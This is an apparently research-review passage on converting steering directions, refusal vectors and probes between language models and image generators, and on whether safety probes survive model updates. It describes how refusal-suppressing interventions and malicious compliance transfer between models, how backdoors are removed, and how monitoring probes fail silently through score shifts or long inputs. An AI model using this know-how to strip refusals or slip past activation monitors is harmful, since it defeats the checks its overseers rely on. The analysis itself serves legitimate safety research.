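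This problem is worst when researchers train a map on the final output. Bello, Chen, Puri and their colleagues trained their map to reproduce the target model's activations, which rules out many such shortcuts. But a large matrix can still memorize a small set of texts, so researchers need to test the map on texts it wasn't trained on.

Testing a map on new texts can show real similarity between models even if the map has far more parameters than data. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) describes maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 parameters, fitted to only 128 texts. On 32 new texts, the maps matched activations to the right text 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, with the best result between Mamba and a transformer. Memorizing the 128 texts couldn't produce these scores, but telling 32 texts apart may require only a rough idea of their topics.

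The most convincing evidence comes from converting the direction for a concept that the map was not specifically fitted to, and showing that the converted direction steers the target model better than a random one. Puri and colleagues did this for ten everyday concepts, using a map that could only rotate or reflect. Chen and colleagues' results for German and Spanish also support shared directions, but their results for Greek show that a map can work for one concept and fail for a closely related one. A failed conversion is weak evidence that two models represent a concept differently, because the map may not have been fitted on suitable text.

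### When conversion is worth the cost

Computing a single direction from scratch in the target model usually takes less data and computing time than converting one from another model. Chen and colleagues computed a language direction from 100 pairs of passages. Fitting one of Bello and colleagues' maps took ten million tokens and an average of 200 minutes on a high-end processor. The maps that Huang and colleagues fitted to a concept's own texts save no work, because a researcher who has the target model's activations on those texts can compute its direction by subtraction.

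Conversion makes more sense for tools that take a lot of computation to rebuild. Fitting the maps between the two Pythia models took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE for the larger one, not counting the computation used to run the models and collect activations. Puri and colleagues estimate that their approach reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100, because one map gives access to thousands of labelled features. Conversion could also help a developer who has a direction but not the texts used to find it, perhaps because they are private.

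Using one model as a common reference reduces the number of maps needed. Converting directly between every pair of seven models takes 42 maps, one for each ordered pair. If one of the seven is the reference, six maps are enough to bring its labelled features to the others, at least for one layer in each. But every model then depends on the reference model's dictionary, so a concept that the dictionary lacks or mislabels will be missing or mislabelled in all of them.

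## Can a safety intervention be moved to a different model?

A direction that makes one language model refuse harmful requests can be converted to make another model refuse more of them. In one test, the converted direction worked about as well as the second model's own. Converted directions have also reduced unsafe output from image generators, but researchers steered the generators' text encoders, so the results are weak evidence about the networks that draw the pictures.

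For most concepts, computing a new direction in the target model takes less work than converting one from another model. Safety is a partial exception, because computing the direction requires unsafe material, such as prompts for violent or sexual images, that a developer may be unwilling or forbidden to collect. Researchers have therefore tried to convert safety directions using mostly or entirely harmless texts.

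### Backdoors and refusal in language models

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, converted steering vectors with learned maps, in experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They worked on three tasks:

- making a model refuse harmful prompts
- removing a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger planted in training that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears
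- "corrupted capabilities", a new task in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor, so that the intervention should remove one and keep the other

They report that converted vectors changed the models' outputs in predictable ways, and that vectors from smaller models could steer larger ones.

The backdoor result should be interpreted differently from the refusal result. Chat models from different developers all learn to refuse, so they might come to represent refusal similarly without anyone intending it. Two models share a backdoor only if someone plants it in both. Successful conversion therefore suggests that similar fine-tuning produces corresponding directions. It doesn't help a developer who suspects an unknown backdoor and has no infected source model from which to compute a vector.

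The corrupted-capabilities task helps rule out the possibility that a vector stops a backdoor merely by disrupting the model, since that disruption would probably destroy the useful knowledge too.

Oozeer and colleagues also trained autoencoders to map activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They proposed using the autoencoders as "lightweight safety switches" that turn a behaviour on or off while the model runs. Such a switch may work better in one direction than the other, because when Du and colleagues patched activations between base and post-trained models, patching from the post-trained model into the base model often failed.

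*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a dictionary shared by two models to transfer a direction for sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user, from Llama to Qwen. *Command-V* (2025) trains small adapters in a donor model and ports their effect to a recipient, using both models' activations on 1,030 general prompts. The ported behaviours include both refusing malicious requests and complying with them. Sudakov and colleagues also found that interventions that suppress refusal can be converted between models. Easy conversion therefore helps people remove safeguards as well as add them.

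*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal direction from a masked diffusion model had no measurable effect on refusal in an ordinary left-to-right model "under an identical intervention scheme". Masked diffusion models fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. If the identical scheme means copying the direction without mapping it into the second model's activation space, we should expect it to fail even if both models represent refusal in the same way, because the axes of their activation spaces are unrelated.

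### Anchor texts as landmarks

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared converted refusal directions with native ones (those computed in the target model itself). Their method describes a direction by its relation to 300 fixed texts, called anchors. They run each model on the anchors, subtract the average activation and scale each result to length 1. A direction *v* then has one coordinate per anchor:

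coordinate *i* = (scaled activation of anchor *i*) · *v*.

Every model uses the same anchors, so the coordinates are comparable even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Kim and Han average the coordinates over several source models and rebuild the direction in the target as

new direction = sum over anchors of (coordinate *i* × target's scaled activation of anchor *i*).

Suppose four anchors lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the source model, and the refusal direction is (1, 0). Its coordinates relative to the anchors are 1, 0, −1 and 0. If the target's space is the source's turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees, the same anchors lie at (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying each target anchor by its coordinate and adding the results gives (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2), which points the same way as the target's refusal direction, (0, 1).

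In their main steering test, Kim and Han used Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models as sources and steered Mistral-7B. They used Mistral-7B's own refusal direction only for comparison. The table shows their "refusal rate" on three sets of prompts. The columns marked +5 show the rate after adding a direction at the highest strength tested, and the last column shows the rate after subtracting it at the same strength.

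| Prompts | Unsteered | Converted, +5 | Native, +5 | Random, +5 | Converted, −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| JailbreakBench | 33% | 65% | 54% | 47% | 22% |
| XSTest | 86% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 54% |

The headline increase of up to 0.46 is the difference between the two extremes on XSTest, 54% and 100%. A developer starts from the unsteered model, which was already at 86%, and so would gain only 14 percentage points. The largest gain over the unsteered model was 32 points, on JailbreakBench, but a random direction also gained 14 points there. On WildJailbreak, the converted direction beat the random one by only 4 points on 100 prompts, which could easily be chance.

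The measure can also overstate refusals, because Kim and Han count any output that the classifier LlamaGuard 3 rates safe, including harmless but useless answers. This matters because steering at a strength of 5 can damage the model. In a separate test on school mathematics, steering in a random direction at that strength cut Mistral's accuracy from 64% to 14%. Some of the refusals are real. For example, the steered model apologized and declined to write a body-shaming campaign that it wrote when steered the other way. But a better test would count explicit refusals and check whether the model also starts refusing harmless requests.

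With those reservations, the converted direction did about as well as Mistral's own. It did much worse for other behaviours. At the same strength, it had only 27% of the native direction's effect on the sentiment of Mistral's text and 38% of its effect on emotion.

Refusal may have converted better because 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks such as HarmBench. The refusal direction points from harmless requests towards harmful ones, so harmful anchors tend to get higher coordinates than harmless ones. The sum that rebuilds the direction is then close to a difference between Mistral's own activations on harmful and harmless texts. One would compute a native direction in nearly the same way, except that here the source models' coordinates determine which texts count as harmful.

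The method saves labelling, but Kim and Han still ran harmful prompts through the target model. They checked that no anchor appears word for word in the test sets. Varying the number of anchors from 75 to 600 had little effect on how well the coordinates could detect a behaviour, but every pool drew equally on the same 15 benchmarks. Removing the safety benchmarks from the pool and repeating the steering test would show whether harmless anchors are enough.

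Kim and Han also used labelled data from the target model to choose the layer. For each model, they chose the layer where its directions agreed best with those of the other families, which requires the target's native directions. Choosing layers this way probably made little difference to detection, because using the same relative depth in every model gave nearly identical results. They don't report the same check for steering.

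### Why Gemma is an outlier

How well a direction transfers depends on the model family. In anchor coordinates, the refusal directions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with each other, but only 0.23 to 0.30 with Gemma's. For factual questions and scientific reasoning, Gemma's directions had slightly negative cosines with those of the other families. A classifier trained on four families and tested on the fifth ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 80% of the time when the fifth was Gemma, and 93% to 97% of the time when it was another family.

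Sudakov and colleagues also found that conversions involving Gemma were worse, so the problem isn't limited to the anchor method. But Puri and colleagues used a Gemma model as their reference and steered Llama successfully, which suggests that Gemma's concepts do correspond to those of other models. The anchor method may work especially poorly with Gemma because it never corrects for how much activations vary along each axis. If a few axes with very large values dominate Gemma's activations, they will also dominate its coordinates. Repeating the comparison with a fitted rotation would help to show how much of the problem comes from Gemma and how much from the method.

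Model size seems to matter less than model family. Kim and Han compared 11 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and directions for the same behaviour still clustered together, except Gemma's, which were again separate. This comparison didn't include steering, so it doesn't show how the target model's size affects the change in behaviour.

### From a language model to image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) took a safety direction from a language model and used it to make image generators safer, without showing the generators any unsafe prompts.

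They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a city sidewalk and a bloodied corpse in the same place. The direction is the average difference between the source model's activations on the two versions. To convert it for the other model, they fitted maps using 27,000 harmless texts from WikiText and two collections of image captions, with a fifth held out for validation and testing. One map was a rotation and another was ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights. A third, a small neural network, did about as well as ridge regression.

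A map fitted on harmless texts may stretch or shrink an unsafe direction arbitrarily, so they set the converted direction's length separately, using the typical size of activations in each model. Without this step, steering was weaker and less consistent. They then added the direction to every token's vector in the generator's text encoder.

The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The first number is the share of images from the 4,703 I2P prompts that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe. The second is CLIP similarity to harmless captions (higher is better).

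| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 0.319 | 28.6% / 0.309 | 38.4% / 0.332 | 30.4% / 0.319 |
| Native direction | 8.5% / 0.306 | 9.6% / 0.296 | 16.3% / 0.318 | 9.1% / 0.288 |
| Converted, ridge | 11.0% / 0.306 | 12.4% / 0.297 | 17.1% / 0.319 | 10.5% / 0.287 |
| Converted, rotation | 3.8% / 0.308 | 3.5% / 0.284 | 8.7% / 0.297 | 0.2% / 0.249 |
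| Random direction | 28.1% / 0.313 | 29.9% / 0.306 | 22.2% / 0.279 | 17.1% / 0.274 |
| Names of unsafe categories | 14.9% / 0.296 | 17.9% / 0.290 | 40.7% / 0.331 | 28.3% / 0.318 |

The ridge map achieved 85% to 96% of the native direction's reduction in unsafe images, with almost the same CLIP similarity in all four generators. This suggests that the map nearly recovered the native direction itself. The algebra of the fit doesn't guarantee such a match here, although it did for the maps that Huang and colleagues fitted to a concept's own texts, because Poppi and colleagues used several times more texts than the models have dimensions, and none of the safe and unsafe pairs.

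WikiText comes from Wikipedia, whose articles describe wars and murders, so the texts probably varied along directions related to violence even though none of them asked for a violent picture. This may explain why harmless texts were enough here, although Chen and colleagues' map failed to convert a direction for Greek. The texts may have covered nudity less well. Separate results for each category of unsafe content would show whether the ridge map converts some categories better than others.

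### What the random directions reveal

On the two FLUX models, a random direction hardly changed the share of unsafe images, so the converted direction's effect there must depend on where it points. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image, random directions produced much of the reduction that the ridge map did. They lowered the share of unsafe images by 16.2 percentage points on Qwen-Image, compared with 21.3 for the ridge map, and by 13.3 points on Z-Image, compared with 19.9.

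The random directions also did more damage. On Qwen-Image, CLIP similarity to harmless captions fell by 0.053 with the random direction and by 0.013 with the ridge map. The random direction may have reduced unsafe images partly through this damage, because a picture that no longer shows what the prompt describes is less likely to show anything unsafe. But the ridge map removed more unsafe images while keeping pictures closer to their captions, so damage can't explain its whole effect. This evidence is weaker on Z-Image, where similarity fell by 0.045 with the random direction and by 0.032 with the ridge map.

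A fairer comparison would weaken the random direction until it did as much damage as the ridge map, then compare the shares of unsafe images. It would also use many random directions, because a single one could be unusually disruptive.

The rotation reduced unsafe images the most, but it severely degraded image quality on Z-Image. Only 0.2% of images were unsafe, but they matched their captions even less closely than with the random direction. FID, which measures how far images drift from a reference set, rose from 31.7 to 73.5 with the rotation, but only to 42.2 with the ridge map. The low rate of unsafe images is therefore probably due largely to images that don't match the prompt. On Flux1-Schnell, the rotation beat the native direction on both safety and similarity to captions. But on 1,000 adversarial prompts from another benchmark, the rotation left 7.6% of images unsafe, compared with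 6.4% for the ridge map and 4.0% for the native direction.

The last row of the table shows a simpler method that needs no source model. Poppi and colleagues joined the names of the unsafe categories into one string and used the target encoder's vector for that string. On Flux1-Schnell, this achieved 71% of the reduction that the native direction did, but it harmed similarity more than the ridge map. It failed on Qwen-Image and Z-Image. A developer working with FLUX might try it before fitting any map.

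Poppi and colleagues extended the test to Wan2.2, a video generator, and highlighted a fall in unsafe videos from about 75% to 7%. As with Kim and Han's headline figure, the higher number comes from a model steered in the opposite direction, so part of the drop comes from first making the generator less safe.

### The conversion is between two text models

Even for image generators, the maps connect one text model to another, much like those in earlier experiments. Qwen-Image and Z-Image use Qwen language models as text encoders, and in the FLUX models Poppi and colleagues steered only T5, another language model.

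The image network then receives text vectors like those of a safer prompt. Moving the vectors for "bloodied corpse" towards those for a man lying still has much the same effect as rewriting the prompt. Any generator that follows its prompt would draw a safer picture, even if its image network represented violence completely differently from the language model. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their steering acts through the text and isn't guaranteed to remove unsafe mechanisms inside the generator.

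The results for different source models fit this explanation. With the ridge map, a Qwen source gave the lowest share of unsafe images on both generators with Qwen encoders and the highest on both FLUX models, although the differences on Z-Image were tiny. Larger sources brought no clear benefit when Poppi and colleagues replaced each source with a larger model from the same family and steered Flux1-Schnell. The larger Llama and Mistral models steered less strongly but did less damage, and the larger Qwen model made almost no difference.

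The FLUX results also help explain why Lee and colleagues reduced nudity by just 28% when they edited only FLUX's CLIP encoder. Poppi and colleagues steered T5 instead, leaving CLIP unchanged, and cut unsafe images on Flux1-Schnell by 64%. The two teams measured different kinds of content, but the contrast supports the idea that most unsafe content enters FLUX through T5.

The effect that remains after these controls is still useful. A developer can take a safety direction from one text model, convert it using harmless texts, and apply it to another text model that feeds an image generator. The converted direction gives most of the benefit of a direction found in the second model itself.

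### Steering inside the image network

Steering directions computed in one version of an image model can work nearly as well in another. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) used directions computed inside FLUX.1 to change the text vectors as they leave each of its 19 double-stream blocks. They also tested directions from FLUX.1[schnell], a distilled version, in the non-distilled FLUX.1[dev]. Across the I2P prompts, a detector found 605 instances of nudity without steering, 152 with dev's own directions and 156 with schnell's.

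The directions needed no conversion, but the two models are closely related, so this is comparable to moving a direction between a language model and its fine-tune. Konovalova and colleagues also steered the summary vector from CLIP, which both models use. In a separate test of removing the character Snoopy on schnell, steering that vector alone had only a small effect. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from steering the text stream inside the blocks.

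The choice of block also matters. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to steer FLUX.1 Dev at three places. Each autoencoder was adapted from six categories of unsafe content to a seventh, so the paper tests transfer between risks, not between models. Without steering, 24.7% of images were unsafe. Steering the text encoder lowered this to 20.5% and changed the images least of the three. Steering a double-stream block lowered it to 18.9%, but steering a single-stream block, where text and image tokens are mixed, left it at 24.4%. If a direction converted from another model failed in a late block, that would therefore be weak evidence against a shared concept, because a direction from the image network itself might fail there too.

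To test whether a language model and an image network share a concept, researchers could take these steps.

1. Run both models on the same harmless prompts. In the generator, record the activations of the image patches at a chosen block and denoising step, and average them over the picture.
2. Fit a map from the language model's activations to these averages, and use it to convert the safety direction.
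3. Leave the text encoders and the text stream alone, and add the converted direction only to the image patches.
4. Compare the result with a direction computed from the image patches themselves and with many random directions, setting each strength so that all of them preserve harmless captions equally well.

Researchers would need to fit and test maps at several steps, because the network relies on the text less as generation proceeds. At the first step, the image patches are mostly noise and the network relies heavily on the text. According to an analysis that Konovalova and colleagues cite, text features account for 89.9% of the measured influence at the first of schnell's four steps and 5.4% at the last.

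Even with a positive result, the map might be detecting information that attention copied from the prompt into the image patches, rather than anything the network has learned about how pictures look. To avoid this problem, researchers could start from an existing picture. They could add some noise to a photograph of a snowy street, give the generator an empty prompt, and subtract the language model's converted direction for snow from the image patches. If this removed the snow and subtracting random directions didn't, the words of a prompt couldn't be the reason.

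## What does weak transfer mean for reusing safeguards?

A safeguard that relies on where a model represents a concept can stop working after a model update without causing an error, so a developer has to retest it. The tests required depend on which of the five transfer claims the safeguard relies on.

Whether a safeguard can be reused also depends on how the model was updated. The locations and directions found for concepts in the old version can still work after further training of the same weights, but not after retraining from random weights. Users can't tell from a new version number which of these happened.

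### What each safeguard relies on

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to carry over | Would anyone notice a failure? | What to recheck after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that monitors activations | Same layer, and same direction without conversion | Rarely, because a broken probe that flags nothing looks like a working one with nothing to flag | Scores on known harmful and harmless inputs, at the threshold in use |
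| Steering vector | Same layer, same direction and same effect | Sometimes: too strong a push garbles the output, but too weak a push is easy to miss | Behaviour with the vector, without it and with a random one, including on harmless requests |
| Concept erasure | Same effect after further training, or same method in a new model | Only if somebody prompts for the concept | Prompts that name, misspell or imply the concept, and prompts for similar concepts |
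| Edit to a fact | Same effect after further training, or same method in a new model | Usually for the fact itself, less often for its consequences | The original question, rewordings and related facts |
| Freezing chosen layers during fine-tuning | Same address, or same relative depth in a new model | Not by inspecting the frozen weights, which stay unchanged either way | Behaviour after the fine-tuning |

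Probes and steering vectors are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can attach an old one to a new model. Erasures and fact edits change the weights, so further training can undo them, and a model trained from scratch won't have them.

An old probe stops with an error on a new model if the two models represent tokens with vectors of different lengths. A probe from Llama 2 7B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, would fail this way on Qwen2 7B, which uses 3,584. Llama 3.1 8B also uses 4,096, so the same probe would run on it but return meaningless scores.

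Software for running probes makes explicit that they depend on specific locations in a model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes while a model serves users. A configuration file lists the layers and token positions to read and the probe that receives each reading. The library has fallbacks for probes that respond too slowly, but attaching a probe to the wrong layer would not trigger them, because the probe would still respond on time.

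A safeguard can also keep only part of its effect, as HiRM's edited text encoder did when it was moved from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX. A developer who checked only that the encoder still had some effect would have approved it for both models.

### A probe can rank inputs perfectly and flag nothing

The five transfer claims leave out one thing that a probe needs, which is for its scores to stay on the same scale. Suppose a probe flags any input that scores above 1.5, and an update changes its scores in one of two ways:

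| | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs | Flagged at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | All harmful inputs |
| Every score falls by 1.6 | −1.6 to −0.6 | 0.4 to 1.4 | Nothing |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 1.4 | Nothing |

Every score can fall by the same amount even if the concept's direction hasn't changed. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · activation + *b*.

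If the update adds the same vector *d* to every activation, every score changes by *w* · *d*, which here is −1.6. Harmful inputs still score higher than harmless ones, so a test that measures only the ranking would give a perfect result. Lowering the threshold by 1.6, to −0.1, restores the probe's original classifications.

Harmless inputs are enough to find this new threshold, because their scores show the shift. But if only the harmful scores had fallen, the harmless scores would look normal even though the two groups now overlapped. No threshold could separate them, so the developer would have to fit the probe again.

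*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in six chat models after harmful fine-tuning, a harsher change than an ordinary update. Probes fitted before the fine-tuning usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but at the old threshold their accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts worked well in some cases and badly in others.

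A probe may also have been tracking the wrong thing from the start. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers usually validate a probe by checking that it detects the concept and that steering along its direction changes the model's behaviour. A probe can pass both tests by tracking something that tends to accompany the concept. An update or a new group of users could then break that association, even if the model still represents the concept in the same place.

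### Probes in production

Two laboratories have described probes that they built to protect models in public use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic guards its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a smaller language model that reads the text. The system then combines the two scores:

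final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The classifier reads text, so it doesn't depend on where Claude represents concepts. But it receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on. If an update lowered every probe score by 1.6, fewer exchanges would reach the classifier, and the final scores of those that did would fall by 0.88. Adding a second safeguard therefore doesn't remove the need to recheck the first.

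The probe's many false alarms could help warn the developer if its scores drop. More than 99% of the exchanges it escalated were ultimately not flagged, so its escalation rate depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. A sudden fall in that rate from 5.5% would reveal that scores had dropped for all exchanges. If scores had dropped only for harmful exchanges, the rate would hardly change, and the developer would need to send known harmful prompts through the live system to detect the drop.

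Anthropic appears to have fitted separate probes for different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained an experimental probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5. The paper's main text doesn't say when a new version requires a new probe, or whether the researchers tried the old probe first.

The experimental probe read all of the model's layers at once, and versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer also removes the need to find the best one again after an update. But the probe then depends on the directions in every layer, so a change in any of them could shift its scores.

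Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks read a single layer in the middle of the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, and used the same data to set its threshold. The results informed the probes that Google runs in its Gemini models. The main text doesn't discuss refitting the probes for later versions of Gemini.

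Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can fail on longer inputs even if the model stays the same. A probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks embedded in very long ones, while a probe of the same type also trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. If an update lets users submit longer documents, a developer should retest the probe on long inputs, even if the concept's direction is unchanged.

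Small shifts in score may matter especially when detecting cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that the boundary between legitimate defensive work and forbidden offensive work is often subtle. Many legitimate requests probably score close to the threshold, so a slight shift could change how the system treats them.

A safeguard's design can be reused on another model even if its trained probe can't. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model has the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. *Claude Opus 5 Security & Safety* (Pignati, 2026), an analysis from a company that sells AI security products, describes these safeguards as a probe on all traffic followed by a language-model classifier. This match is evidence that the method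 transfers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic used the same probe weights in both models.

### The right location can be the wrong place to intervene

Finding a concept again in an updated model may not be enough to reuse safeguards other than probes, because they have to change what the model does and not just detect the concept.

Researchers first examined this problem closely in work on editing facts. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and their editing method, ROME, worked well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it worked because of the tracing. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several different layers. They scored each edit as

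(probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

Edits generally did not work better at layers where the fact had a strong tracing effect, as they should have if tracing had identified the best place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

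These percentages may understate how useful tracing is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, layer choice explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

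They suggest that a fact can be overridden at many layers, regardless of which layers the model uses. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh information from others. On this view, causal tracing is a reasonable way to find where a model carries information, but choosing where to edit the model is a separate question. Their experiments covered short English statements of fact in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for much larger models.

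Later results are mixed. Sen Sharma and colleagues could edit facts in Mamba at a wide range of layers, which fits Hase and colleagues' explanation. But in the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion, Basu and colleagues' edit worked only in the attention layer that tracing had identified. An image generator's text encoder may have fewer alternative places to intervene than a full language model.

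For safeguards, it matters more whether a located region can be defended. Lee and colleagues found that protecting the layers where they had located refusal did not preserve refusal under harmful fine-tuning, although this protection could help when a few harmful examples entered the training data by accident. So even if a developer finds refusal in the same layers after an update, they can't conclude that protecting those layers will keep the model safe.

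### What it costs to localize again

The amount of computation needed depends mainly on the method. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that causal tests take more computation in proportion to the number of parts tested. Tracing a ten-token prompt through a 32-layer model, one token and layer at a time, takes 320 runs. Testing every MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-7B separately would take more than half a million runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often rank the parts using gradients, then run causal tests on only the most promising ones.

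Refitting a probe for a new model takes much less work than building the first one, because most of the work is in producing and labelling the training prompts, which a developer has to do only once. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. To refit such a probe, a developer runs the same prompts through the new model, records the activations and fits a new linear classifier. The prompts can also come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor. In this study, Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, and the probes used activations from a Claude 3 model.

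Some probes need less data. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic used small, generic datasets to train probes that detect when a prompt will trigger bad behaviour planted in a model. The datasets drew on no special knowledge of that model.

Very long inputs can make refitting a probe expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training them on short prompts, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. They largely avoided this cost with better probe designs. One probe trained only on short prompts had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long ones.

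A developer could also avoid localization by monitoring text alone, but this takes more computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a separate classifier can add about 25% to the computation a model needs, compared with about 0.1% for a probe. They call the probe figure illustrative, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model. Combining the two takes much less computation than running a large classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation for its whole production system at roughly 1%.

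### When to reuse a safeguard and when to start again

Reuse is fast, which matters when a new model is about to be deployed without safeguards of its own. It also helps people who don't have the data used to build a safeguard. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a public chat model may have the developer's refusal direction but no collection of harmful requests. Poppi and colleagues could convert safety directions without running unsafe prompts through the target generator.

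Testing a reused safeguard requires much of the same data as building a new one, because developers need harmful inputs to check that a probe still catches them. Poppi and colleagues likewise needed thousands of risky prompts to show that their converted directions worked. Developers can install a reused safeguard without such data, but they can't confirm that it works. If they have the data, they could usually fit a new probe with little extra effort.

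Searching again in the new model also has risks. With few examples, the choice of layer or direction may mostly reflect noise, and further training can weaken the signal the researcher is looking for. In the medical version of Llama 2 that Chhabra and colleagues studied, the original refusal direction worked better than a newly extracted one.

Reuse is therefore easiest to justify when the new model is a fine-tune of the old one and the new training had little to do with the concept. Facts and truthfulness fit this description better than refusal does. Reuse also makes sense for tools that take a lot of compute to rebuild, such as large sparse autoencoders, as long as the developer tests the features the safeguard uses.

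Developers have the strongest reason to localize a concept again when they have trained a new model from scratch, changed the architecture or deliberately trained the behaviour that the safeguard controls. They also have a strong reason to do so for most monitoring probes, because the effort of fitting a new probe is small compared with the harm that an unnoticed failure could allow. If they have good labelled data, the old probe is mainly useful for comparison with the new one.

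A developer can run the old and new probes together on the updated model for a while. The inputs that only one probe flags are the most useful to check by hand. If the new probe catches harmful requests that the old one misses at every reasonable threshold, the update changed more than the scale of the scores. If the old probe catches requests that the new one misses, the new probe's training data probably lack similar examples, and the developer can add some before retiring the old probe.
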